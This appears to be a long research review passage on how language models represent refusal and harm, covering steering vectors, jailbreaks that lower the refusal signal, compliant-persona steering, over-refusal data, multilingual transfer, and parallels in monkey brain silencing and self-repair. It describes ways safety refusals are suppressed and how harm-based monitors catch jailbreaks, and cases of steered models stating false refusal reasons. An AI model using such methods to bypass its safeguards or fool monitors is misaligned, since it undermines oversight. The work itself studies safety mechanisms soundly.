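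Because harm and refusal are represented separately, a monitor that measures the harm signal at the end of the instruction can catch requests that a monitor of the refusal signal would miss. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high, and that training a model to accept harmful instructions leaves the harm signal largely intact. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safeguards, a monitor based on the harm signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

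### Kinds of harm

A model's judgment of harm may have parts. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that harmfulness directions differ somewhat between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined these differences for 11 categories in three models. They computed a difference in means for each category and another for all categories together, using prompts matched closely for topic and sentence form. They then subtracted the part of each category's vector that lay along the general one. If the general direction is (1, 0) and a category's vector is (3, 2), the remainder is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the general direction.

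Some of these remainders still carried information about harm. When Park and colleagues added them to harmless requests, the remainders for hate and adult content most changed the models' answers about whether the request could cause harm. The ranking of the 11 categories by this effect was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The rankings by how much refusal the remainders caused were less similar, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80.

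In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by just 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1%. If refusal simply followed the strength of judged harm, the remainder for hate should have caused far more refusals than the one for illegal activity.

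The team kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still varied together in the data behind every vector. The team reduced this weakness by taking the vectors from the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found a representation of harm but not of refusal.

Park and colleagues also found that adding a remainder usually made the hidden state more similar to general harm at later layers, even though the remainder was perpendicular to general harm at the layer where they added it. Random perpendicular pushes had a smaller effect. At least for harm, then, signals that are separate at one layer can merge at a later one.

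### What the decision draws on

A model that can judge right and wrong in general might use all of that knowledge when deciding whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements. The experiment copied hidden activity from one request in each pair into the other, but only along directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. It then measured how much of the effect of swapping all the activity this partial copy reproduced.

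| Number of moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content changed the judgement more, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as copying all 16 moral directions. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a fairly narrow cue of harm. But 42 pairs are too few to establish the gap between the two columns statistically, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one set of tests, so there was little refusal to explain.

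In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so its refusals appear to draw on moral content broadly. The decision to refuse also seemed to form at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons in text before replying, the decision could still change after the prompt had ended. When the experimenter planted incriminating reasoning, the model refused 7 out of 7 harmless requests. Refusals in these models may come from different inputs and form at different times, even if they sound alike.

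The persona a model has adopted also affects refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that steering two models towards a compliant persona greatly reduced refusal. Removing the persona component in certain late layers restored refusal, while removing a random component did not. The persona and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so steering towards the persona was not simply steering against the refusal direction.

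Adding the refusal direction at an early layer did not bring refusals back, but adding it at late layers partly did. This suggests that the model had already computed a refusal signal and that the persona kept it from reaching the output. The persona therefore comes before refusal, as the paper's title puts it, only in the sense that it affects whether the model refuses. Zhong and Li also found that many of the steered replies were incoherent, including more than half of Llama's, so the model did not always comply when it stopped refusing.

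### One late signal or several?

These results have two possible explanations. Different causes of refusal may combine into a single signal shortly before the reply, and the steering experiments may change that signal. Or refusal may have no single representation, and researchers may keep finding one direction because of how they chose their prompts and measured success.

The first reading explains more of the evidence on safety refusal. It accounts for why one dimension gives nearly full control, why the refusal direction varies less than the harmfulness direction from one kind of harm to another, and why pushes along nearly perpendicular directions can all change the same behaviour. It also fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the refusal signal at the end of the prompt in OLMo comes from many attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. The most important head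 supplied 11.7% of the measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

All of these contributors write into a low-dimensional space. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activity patterns effectively fills, and it equals n when the variance is spread evenly over n dimensions. At the token where the models commit to a reply, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At tokens within the request, it was above 33 in the three models for which Reblitz-Richardson gives a comparison.

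The same narrowness applies to moral judgements, which pass through the same token along directions that differ from refusal's. The cosine similarity between the moral and refusal directions was 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Whether these values are small depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 entries of Llama's hidden state but 0.26 for 15 effective dimensions. A cosine of 0.10 is a clear overlap by the first standard but less than chance would usually give by the second. A low cosine at this token is therefore weak evidence about whether two signals are related. The same caution applies to the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues report, since it involves a direction from the same kind of token.

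*HARC* (2026) adds that, in five model families, the directions for harm and refusal are tightly coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the representation of harm feeds a refusal signal partway through the network and the late layers then turn that signal into words. But a researcher who took both directions from the middle layers might conclude that they were one variable.

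The second reading is right about refusal in general. Wang and colleagues' safety direction did not control refusals the model had been instructed to make, so at least two kinds of refusal do not share the signal this direction acts on. Joad and colleagues extend the comparison to refusals over missing information or ability. Even for safety refusals, the late signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses, because a persona can block the signal after it has formed.

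If the first reading is right and the cause of a safety refusal does not matter once the signal has formed, the language of the request should not matter either. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matches the English one, but the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, is almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01. That comparison used layer 30, where the English signal is suitable for steering. The Bashkir signal peaks only at around layers 35 to 40, so the model may form a similar signal later. Whether the Bashkir signal is different or only later, a fixed vector at one layer would miss it.

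## Eleven kinds of refusal and their shared component

Joad and colleagues tested whether safety refusals have anything in common with other refusals by computing a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of prompt in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. The directions differed considerably, but adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything.

The prompts come from four public datasets, WildGuardMix, SorryBench, CoCoNot and XSTest.

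| Reason to refuse | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | General safety (one set from WildGuardMix, one from CoCoNot), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice the model is not qualified to give |
| A missing ability | Requests the model cannot carry out, such as transcribing audio; questions that treat it as a person |
| An unclear request | Incomplete requests; requests with no determinate answer |
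| No good reason | XSTest, a dataset for studying over-refusal |

Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of one kind and on 32 harmless prompts, read near the end of the prompt. The test set has 200 other prompts, 50 in each of four groups: those the model should refuse and does, those it should refuse but answers, harmless ones it refuses, and harmless ones it answers. Without steering, the model therefore refuses half of the test prompts it should refuse and half of the harmless ones.

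### How different are the directions?

The cosine similarity between two directions in Gemma was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were the most alike, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and XSTest were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines of at least 0.97. The directions fell into two clusters. One contained the six safety sets and XSTest, and the other contained the four sets about missing abilities and unclear requests.

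The cosines are harder to interpret than they look, because ten of the eleven directions use harmless prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average hidden states for two kinds of refusal, and b the average for the harmless prompts. The two directions are m₁ − b and m₂ − b. Now suppose the three averages are unrelated, so that, measured from a common centre, they are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

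(m₁ − b)·(m₂ − b) = b·b = 1

Each direction has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 just because both are compared with the same harmless prompts. The average cosine over all 55 pairs in Gemma is 0.55.

Some of the apparent similarity between safety and non-safety refusals may come from differences between datasets. For XSTest and the WildGuardMix safety set, the refused and harmless prompts come from the same dataset, so most of these differences cancel. The directions for these two sets have an average cosine of 0.18 with the four non-safety directions. The sets on hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and advice take their refused prompts from SorryBench but their harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, and their directions have an average cosine of 0.48 with the same four.

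The similarity among safety refusals is better supported. The XSTest direction uses its own harmless prompts, yet its cosine with the crime direction is still 0.72. The clusters also don't simply follow the datasets, since CoCoNot's safety set groups with the other safety sets rather than with the rest of CoCoNot.

### The same effect in different words

Steering Gemma strongly along any of the directions raised its refusal rate from 50% to at least 92% on prompts it should refuse, and from 50% to at least 93% on harmless prompts. Nine of the eleven directions in Llama and ten in Qwen raised both rates to at least 90%.

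The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which reached only 65% and 70% in Llama and left both rates in Qwen about where they started, at 50% and 47%. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person also fell slightly short in Llama, at 88% and 85%.

None of these pushes made a model noticeably better at choosing what to refuse. Accuracy always stayed within 4 percentage points of 50%, which is what a model would score by refusing every test prompt.

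The directions did change the reason a model gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues had another language model classify the steered refusals. In Gemma, all refusals produced by the two missing-ability directions cited the model's limitations, and 76% of those produced by the incomplete-request direction said the request was unclear. Most refusals produced by each safety direction cited harm or ethics. Llama was less consistent, and two of its four non-safety directions most often produced safety reasons.

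The reasons a steered model gives for refusing can be false. A model steered along the incomplete-request direction was asked how to steal money from an old lady, and it replied that it could not understand the question. Nothing was missing from the prompt, and the steering produced the stated reason.

The team checked whether the prompts' subjects were responsible by rewriting the prompts used to build some of the directions. The rewritten prompts kept their subjects but invited a different kind of refusal. A direction built from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities made Gemma cite its limitations in 26 of 50 replies, compared with 6 without steering. Three rewrites of non-safety prompts as safety prompts had smaller effects, raising the number of replies that gave safety reasons from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites had no clear effect.

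*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that directions for missing knowledge and for safety both generally increase refusal but lead to different explanations. The wording can differ even when steering rarely causes refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), activating one set of internal features in Gemma-2-9B made it refuse only 8 of 50 harmless questions, and activating another made it refuse only 7. Asked how to learn Spanish, the model called language learning potentially dangerous with one set active and said that a language model cannot personally learn with the other.

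### How unlike directions can have one effect

Suppose each refusal direction is an equal mix of a shared part, s, and a part of its own, u. Let s and all the u's have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, so that

d₁ = (s + u₁)/√2 and d₂ = (s + u₂)/√2

The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is (s·s)/2 = 0.5, but the cosine between either of them and s is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A push of 100 units along any of the d's moves the hidden state 71 units along s. If only s affects refusal in the later layers, each of these pushes has the same effect on refusal, and the u's can affect the wording.

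If every pair of directions has cosine c, the shared part makes up √c of each push's length. That is 63% for a cosine of 0.4 and 77% for 0.6, so pushes can differ much less in their effects than in their directions.

The account also suggests that exceptions are likely among directions with cosines near zero, because two such directions cannot both contain a large shared part unless their other parts partly oppose each other. The incomplete-request direction has some of the lowest cosines with the safety directions in Gemma, and it also worked worst in Llama and Qwen.

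*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides more direct evidence that dissimilar vectors can work through the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues produced refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, one by difference in means and two by training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they found a subset of roughly a tenth of the connections between model components that reproduced 85% of its effect.

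The connections for different vectors overlapped by around 90% or more. The connections found with one vector reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%. Steering mainly changed what attention heads copied from other tokens, and hardly depended on changing which tokens they attended to. But all three vectors concerned safety refusals, so the experiment does not show that a vector for refusing unclear requests works through the same connections.

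The rest of each vector may matter little because the later layers are nearly insensitive to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the first-order effect of a vector v as αJv. Each row of the matrix J is a gradient like g, which gives the sensitivity of one output to each entry of the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0, v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect.

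Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness and formality, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made a negligible difference on average. This result is weaker support than it seems, because the original and altered vectors would also count as equivalent if both had very little effect.

Even if different refusals share a component, it may reflect only their common wording and not a decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model produces its first word, and all eleven sample refusals they print begin with "I". The shared component could also be several separate signals that the later layers add up, as in the earlier cone example.

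Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them, and no single direction accounted for every refusal.

### Weaker pushes

Near-total refusal is a ceiling, and it can hide differences between directions. If one push is twice as strong as it needs to be and another is only just strong enough, both will produce a refusal rate of about 100%. The appendix to Joad and colleagues' paper gives results for weaker pushes in Gemma, where the two clusters separate clearly:

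| Direction | Cosine with the crime direction | Over-refusal at strength 30 | Over-refusal at strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 38% | 47% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 38% | 66% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 0.48 | 38% | 69% |
| No determinate answer | 0.57 | 40% | 71% |
| XSTest | 0.72 | 65% | 96% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 0.73 | 59% | 99% |
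| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 82% | 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 60% | 99% |
| General safety (CoCoNot) | 0.89 | 56% | 96% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 65% | 100% |
| Crime | 1.00 | 66% | 100% |

At strength 30, the non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40% of harmless prompts, and the safety directions 56 to 82%.

The more likely explanation is that the clusters control the same thing with different efficiency, rather than different things. At strength 60, the non-safety directions gave over-refusal rates of 47 to 71%, fairly close to those of the safety directions at strength 30. Refusal rates on prompts the model should refuse were also similar, at 94 to 100% for the non-safety directions and 95 to 99% for the safety directions, although both ranges are close to the 100% maximum.

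The first-order formula for steering predicts roughly this pattern. If the later layers respond to something close to the crime direction, a non-safety direction has about half the overlap with it and needs about twice the strength. However, the cosine does not predict the order of effectiveness within the safety cluster, where at strength 30 the direction for unqualified advice is the most effective.

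Llama's results support the same conclusion, and its rates are below the ceiling. At strength 1.0, the four non-safety directions gave average refusal and over-refusal rates of 50.5% and 31.5%. The safety directions gave 53.7% and 32.6% at strength 0.75.

The starting rates in these experiments are uncertain. According to the appendix, both rates begin at 50%, but Llama's table begins at 44% and 26%, and in Gemma a push of strength 10 gives an over-refusal rate of only 20 to 29%. It is therefore safer to compare directions at the same strength than to estimate how far each one moved the model.

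The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. The team used an automatic classifier, which agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of the replies where the humans agreed with one another. But it sometimes counted requests for clarification as refusals. For example, when someone asked where to take a friend to dinner and the reply asked what food the friend liked, the classifier labelled the reply a refusal. With a narrower definition, the directions for unclear requests might look less like the safety directions.

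### A common core of latents?

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared component. For each kind of refusal, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered. They conclude that all eleven kinds share a core of latents, alongside a longer tail of specialised ones.

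At the three layers examined, the lists of the top 1,000 latents for any two kinds of refusal shared between 731 and 977 latents. Two random lists of that length would share about 61. The paper also reports that between 878 and 893 latents appear in all eleven lists at each layer, which cannot be right because some pairs of lists share fewer than 800.

The overlap may not measure a shared refusal mechanism. CoCoNot's safety prompts have the least typical list, which shares at most 829 latents with any other, but their direction has a cosine above 0.8 with four of the other directions. The lists are also very long for a method in which only a few latents are active at a time. If fewer than 1,000 latents are more active on refused prompts, ties will fill the rest of each list and inflate the overlap.

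Steering gives better evidence. For each kind of refusal, the team averaged the directions of the top ten latents and added the result to the hidden state. In Gemma, this raised refusal from 50% to between 71% and 100%, and also raised over-refusal. Random latents had much weaker effects.

The labels that a language model gave the latents also fit the idea of a core and a tail. Latents shared across many settings received labels such as "harmful content requests", while more specialised ones seemed to respond to requests for crime instructions, exact predictions of the future or translations of audio. But some of the shared latents received several labels. One appeared to detect harmful public messages in the combined data and unsupported media requests in prompts about missing abilities.

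Such a latent might mix unrelated things, or it might affect the output the same way in both cases, as the "John" neuron does. Labels based only on what activates a latent cannot show which is true.

### Refusals that are mistakes

The direction named after over-refusal may not represent over-refusal. According to the paper, the refused prompts in its dataset are XSTest's unsafe prompts, which a model ought to refuse. If so, the direction is another safety direction, which would explain why it falls in the safety cluster.

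The four groups of prompts allow a better test. One can take the average hidden state for harmful prompts the model refuses and subtract the average for harmful prompts it answers, then do the same for harmless prompts. If refusal were one variable whose effect added to that of harm, the two differences would point in the same direction.

In Joad and colleagues' data, the average cosine between the differences was only 0.28. Noise explains part of the gap but probably not most of it, because repeated estimates of the difference among harmless prompts had an average cosine of 0.77 with one another. The result is still not decisive, because the harmful prompts a model answers may differ in subject or style from those it refuses.

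*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found a similar partial overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average direction for over-refusals had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests at layer 17. Over-refusal directions also varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and the hidden states of over-refused requests spread over more dimensions. A developer who used a safety-refusal probe to count mistaken refusals could therefore miss many of them.

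### The same refusal in other languages

Another cross-context test changes the language but keeps the kind of refusal the same. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether directions computed in one language control refusal in others. The directions transferred almost perfectly between languages in which models reliably refuse harmful requests.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, a close relative of Persian, in Qwen2.5-14B. The model's safety training worked much less well in some of these languages than in others:

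| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction transferred almost completely to Belarusian, but only partly to Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at the layer used, yet adding the English direction still roughly halved the share of harmful Bashkir requests that the model answered. The later layers can therefore respond to the English direction during a Bashkir conversation, even though Bashkir prompts hardly seem to produce it at the earlier layer.

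Transfer the other way was much weaker. The Belarusian direction had strong effects in most of the languages tested, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. One likely reason is that the researcher computed the directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. In a language where the model answers about nine out of ten harmful requests, the difference between the two may contain information about harm or topic but very little about refusal.

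Similarity to the English direction also peaks at different depths, after layer 30 for Bashkir and at around layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. These findings come from one model and from machine translations, which the researcher checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

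## Parietal neurons that follow a decision, and what silencing them shows

Adding a direction to a language model's hidden state can change its behaviour even when removing the same direction does little. Neuroscientists found a similar puzzle in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey's parietal cortex. When a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving and answers with an eye movement, the activity of many LIP neurons closely tracks the decision as it forms. Yet in one well-known experiment, silencing these neurons had no measurable effect on the monkeys' judgements.

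### Choice probability

To measure how closely a neuron follows a decision, researchers show an animal the same ambiguous stimulus many times and sort the trials by the animal's choice. The neuron's choice probability is the chance that it fired more on a random trial that ended in one choice than on a random trial that ended in the other, which is an AUROC with the animal's choice as the label. Suppose a neuron fired 5, 7 and 9 times on three trials that ended in "right", and 4, 6 and 8 times on three that ended in "left". The "right" count is higher in 6 of the 9 pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67.

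A neuron with a high choice probability does not necessarily help cause the choice, and the same is true of any unit that varies with a response. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* that the decision may instead feed back to the neuron, or that something else, such as a recent reward or a planned movement, may affect both.

Even if neurons influence the decision and not the reverse, choice probability does not show which neurons contribute to it. Suppose an animal chooses "right" whenever the average of 10,000 noisy neurons is above zero. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, each neuron has a choice probability of about 0.505. If the noise instead has a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of neurons, each neuron's choice probability rises to about 0.545. A neuron that shares this noise but is not part of the average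 also has a choice probability of about 0.545, because the shared noise predicts the choice.

### Silencing two areas

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared LIP with the visual area MT in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of drifting stripes for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the overall direction of motion.

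The mean choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. If firing is roughly Gaussian, a typical neuron's average response differed between the two choices by about 0.14 standard deviations in MT and 0.74 in LIP. However, the comparison favoured LIP, because the team placed one target where the LIP neurons respond and counted their spikes in a 400-millisecond window shortly before the eye movement. By then, the neurons could have been following the planned movement rather than the judgement behind it.

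The team then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons firing, and confirmed the silence with electrodes. They estimated that each injection silenced cortex within a radius of at least 2.5 millimetres. To measure the effect on behaviour, they fitted the monkeys' choices with the curve

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

where P is the probability of choosing one of the targets and x is the strength of motion towards it. The slope β measures the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and a shift in the midpoint α is a bias towards one target.

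| Area | Mean choice probability | Sessions with silencing | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | −68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | −3.7% (not significant) |

An unbiased monkey with β = 2 would choose correctly 88% of the time at x = 1. If β fell by 68.5%, that would drop to 65%. When the team moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons do not cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys inattentive. Silencing LIP caused no significant bias either. The LIP result is fairly precise, since the reported test statistic implies that the LIP injections were unlikely to have cut sensitivity by more than about 9%.

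To check that the LIP injections had any effect, Katz and colleagues gave the monkeys a second task. Two targets flashed briefly, and the monkey was then free to look towards either remembered location. With LIP silenced, the monkeys made 8.88% fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes the same difference between tasks in rodents, where silencing the posterior parietal cortex changed free choices but not perceptual judgements.

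Another part of the brain might have taken over the motion task, so the team looked for signs of compensation. They found none within sessions or from one session to the next. In 13 sessions they tested the monkeys while still infusing the drug, and saw no temporary deficit. In six more sessions they put both targets on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, so that the other hemisphere could compensate less, and again found no clear effect.

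These checks are evidence against slow compensation and a takeover by the other hemisphere, but they don't rule out an immediate takeover by an area that already carries the same signal. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that LIP may contribute to such decisions alongside other areas without being necessary for them.

### A bias that faded

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that the earlier injections had missed many of the relevant neurons. They mapped the part of LIP where neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, and silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets appeared first.

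In the first 100 trials after the first silencing, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. The bias shrank over the next few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session. (In the fourth, the team silenced the neurons with a drug that acted on a genetically added receptor.) Other neurons must have compensated, possibly in the part of LIP that was still active, but only during the task. When the team offered two of the monkeys pieces of fruit at the end of a session, both still favoured the piece on the unaffected side.

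Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, had already found that using light to suppress MT neurons biased the monkeys' choices only temporarily. Averaging over a long session can easily hide such an effect.

It is less clear that compensation explains the earlier null result. The amount of cortex silenced may matter. In one session, Jeurissen and colleagues injected only 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20, and saw no effect on behaviour. Katz and colleagues injected an average of 7.4 microlitres. But the small injection came in that monkey's fourth session, when its bias had already weakened. Practice may also matter, because in 13 of the 21 sessions in the earlier study, the monkeys performed the task during the infusion and could have adapted as the drug spread. Those in the later study watched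 cartoons during the infusion.

The later study's analysis of fading within sessions includes only sessions that began with a significant bias. This selection exaggerates the later decline, because some of those sessions will have started with a large bias by chance. The decline was also only borderline significant in one of the four monkeys.

Silencing LIP also mainly produced a bias, with inconsistent effects on sensitivity. A monkey that neglects one side of space would show such a bias even if LIP had no part in weighing the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that a bias is to be expected, because the LIP in the other hemisphere was still intact and represents the evidence for both choices. Both explanations fit the data, so although the experiment shows that LIP can influence these decisions, it doesn't show that LIP computes them.

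LIP's role may also depend on the task. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes work by Freedman and colleagues, who trained monkeys to sort motion into categories and answer with an arm movement. Their inactivation experiments indicated that LIP has a causal role in evaluating the stimuli.

### Electrical stimulation

Neuroscientists can also do something like steering by passing a small current through a group of neurons. In the early 1990s, Salzman and colleagues did this in MT, and monkeys more often reported the direction to which the stimulated neurons respond most. In later experiments, monkeys could decline to answer and take a small but certain reward. According to the review *Playing the electric light orchestra*, weak stimulation of MT changed the monkeys' choices without lowering their overall confidence, much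 as a change in the motion on the screen would. Stimulation and silencing therefore both indicate that MT matters for judging motion.

The results in LIP are harder to reconcile. Hanks and colleagues stimulated LIP neurons that represented one of the targets, which slightly biased choices towards that target and changed response times to match. Katz and colleagues object that the stimulation can also activate connected areas, partly through signals that travel backwards along the fibres leading into LIP, so the effect may have started elsewhere. A researcher using a steering vector at least knows exactly which activations it changed.

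### A choice signal in silenced tissue

Hou and colleagues compared choice signals in the same tissue before and after silencing. They used local field potentials, voltage changes that partly reflect the input that neurons receive and so persist when the neurons cannot fire. The team recorded from visual area MT while two monkeys judged motion, and from visual area V4 while two others matched shapes. Silencing the recorded area made the monkeys worse at their task.

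| Frequency of the signal | Choice probability before silencing | Choice probability after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |

Before silencing, the two signals predicted the choice about equally well, and their timing did not reliably differ. The 30–70 Hz signal persisted when the silenced neurons could no longer send output to the rest of the brain, so it cannot have predicted the choice through that output. It may be feedback from areas involved in the decision, or activity shared with other areas that influenced the decision.

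The loss of the 70–150 Hz signal is weaker evidence that the brain used it. Activity at these frequencies closely tracks local firing, so silencing the neurons would remove the signal whether or not other areas used it. All these choice probabilities are also close to 0.5. A third signal, at 5–30 Hz, was present before the stimulus appeared and depended on whether the monkey was rewarded on the previous trial.

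### What a removal can show

A toy network shows how removal experiments can miss a unit that carries a variable and implicate one that doesn't. Units a and b each equal the variable, unit k is always 1, and the output is k times the larger of a and b.

| Units removed | Output when the variable is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |
| k | 0 |

Removing unit *a* alone changes nothing, even though *a* carries the variable and feeds the output. A network can therefore use a unit even when removing it has no effect. Removing unit *k* eliminates the output, but *k* has the same value whatever the variable is, so no decoder could read the variable from it. An effect on the output is therefore not evidence enough that the removed unit carried the variable.

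When researchers silence neurons in a brain, the effect may not come from the targeted neurons. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that using light to silence one patch of a monkey's primary visual cortex made the responses of neighbouring neurons unstable.

Image-recognition networks show a mismatch like the one in LIP. In four such networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes pick out and the units whose removal harms performance. Removing the most selective units caused small deficits at most. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone.

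Some null results on refusal are ambiguous in the same way. When Wang and colleagues ablated the safety directions, a model still refused as instructed. Its refusals may not have depended on those directions, or a second mechanism may have produced the same refusals without them.

### Self-repair in language models

Second routes exist in language models. One of the best-studied examples is in GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to writing the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and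 backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

A backup head can look irrelevant in the intact model, so Gong and colleagues measured how much more removing each head mattered once the three main heads were gone. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, versus 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. It did not identify them when the three heads removed first were other sets whose removal did similar damage (0.40). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly finds, in a vision model, that compensation depends on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

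Compensation occurs in larger models too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's top-scoring word. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower that word's score but now lowered it less.

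This model was trained without dropout, which had been proposed as an explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

On ordinary text the effect is much less consistent. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several models and compared each head's direct contribution to the correct next word's score with how much that score fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the later components overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

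They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the way a model rescales its final hidden state to a standard size before turning it into word scores. Suppose the state is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the first entry favours the right word. Rescaling the state to length 1 makes that entry 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 3 to the entry leaves (3, 8), which has length 8.54, so the rescaled entry is 0.35 instead of the 0.30 it would be if the model still divided by 10. Rescaling has offset about a sixth of the loss, though no other component has changed what it does.

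### Backups or counterweights?

Even the active part of self-repair may not be a reaction to damage. Suppose a component has activity c, normally 1, and a later unit adds 0.7 − 0.7c to the output. The later unit adds nothing in the intact model, so it looks dormant. When a researcher removes the component, the unit adds 0.7, as would a backup that switched on only after a loss. The researcher can distinguish the unit from such a backup only by weakening the component partway.

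| Component's activity, c | Contribution of a unit computing 0.7 − 0.7c | Contribution of a backup that switches on only when c is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

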